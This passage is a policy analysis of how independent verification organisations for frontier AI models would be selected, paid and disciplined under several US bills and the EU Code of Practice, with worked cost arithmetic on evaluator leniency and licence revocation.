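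California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered much more. It would have shielded a developer from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm its model caused, if the developer met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Such a shield makes a lenient verifier very valuable. If a developer faces a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion judgment, full protection is worth $50 million to it, while the assessment might cost $1 million. Connecticut's certificate is worth less, so companies there have less reason to shop around for an easy one. The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect because it gives the developer no immunity for satisfying its IVO.

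The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and it must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. These criteria, much like the Frontier Model Forum's, are about competence and discretion. They don't change who appoints or pays the evaluator.

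The Code excuses a developer from using an outside evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer starts looking early but cannot find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

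The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but a developer could easily exploit it by offering a low fee and an unattractive contract so that no one applies. A regulator could guard against this by asking to see the terms offered and any reasons evaluators gave for declining.

### Can a licence discipline a verifier whom the developer pays?

The theory behind IVOs predates these bills. AI Frontiers traces it to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose "regulatory markets" would have developers buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball proposed a similar system and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom turned his version into model legislation. They argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon become outdated. They expect private verifiers to be closer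 to the technology, and competition to push them to keep improving their methods.

On this view, the developer's payment is tolerable because the government can take away the verifier's whole business. Fathom itself acknowledges that AI assurance has no shared definition of a conflict of interest, and that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might assess. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, so accreditors need to oversee the auditors.

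Critics reply that IVOs can compete for clients by offering either better science or more lenient evaluations, and that developers may prefer the leniency. This is why AI Frontiers prefers insurers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

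The earlier formula can help judge between the two sides. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from one developer, and a more lenient report would raise its chance of keeping that client for the next three years by 20 percentage points. Leniency is then worth 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million. If losing its licence would cost the IVO $20 million a year over the same period, or $60 million in total, it would expect to lose money by being lenient whenever doing so carried more than a 5 percent chance of losing the licence.

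The supporters are right that the threat of losing a licence is powerful, since the IVO has 20 times as much to lose as it expects to gain from leniency. But the threat makes leniency unprofitable only if the chance of punishment is above 5 percent, which depends on how leniency is detected. If the government noticed it only after a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent a year, the chance of punishment over three years would be about 3 percent. The expected loss would then be $1.8 million, which is less than the expected gain. If checks by a second IVO gave a 10 percent chance of catching leniency, the expected loss would be $6 million, which is more than the expected gain.

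The FRONTIER Act already allows such checks, since the Under Secretary may at any time require a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The back-checks in Gujarat were random, so auditors could not tell which readings would be repeated. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to order repeat assessments regularly or at random, or to have a different IVO carry them out. If the developer could pick the second IVO as well, the check would be much weaker. A rule that the government picks the second IVO and the developer pays for it would probably do more for independence than any further disclosure.

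Each IVO proposes its own tests and measures, so a developer could compare the approved plans and choose the least demanding. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. A developer would gain little from shopping around if these specify, for example, how much computing power a test must use and that the IVO must test the model without safeguards, but it could gain a lot if they only require "appropriate" methods.

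The threat of revocation also has to be believable. With three licensed IVOs and five very large developers, revoking one licence might leave two developers without a verifier with room for them, and an official would be tempted to settle for a warning. Credit rating was in a somewhat similar position in 2002, when it had three recognised agencies. GAO would have to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence, so Congress would at least hear about a shortage, but GAO's advice would not bind the Under Secretary.

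All of this depends on a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the bill gives the Under Secretary, from writing the conflict-of-interest rules to collecting incident reports. The only fees the bill collects for the office are for running a register of developers. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that wanted to please AI companies could choose someone who would rarely revoke a licence.

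The newest bills treat evaluators' independence differently. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also relies on IVOs but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If that approval depended heavily on an IVO's report, a developer would have far more to gain from a lenient IVO than under the FRONTIER Act, and the rules on selection and dismissal would matter more. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Developers could not choose or dismiss these evaluators. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect, and until then developers could keep hiring evaluators on their own terms.
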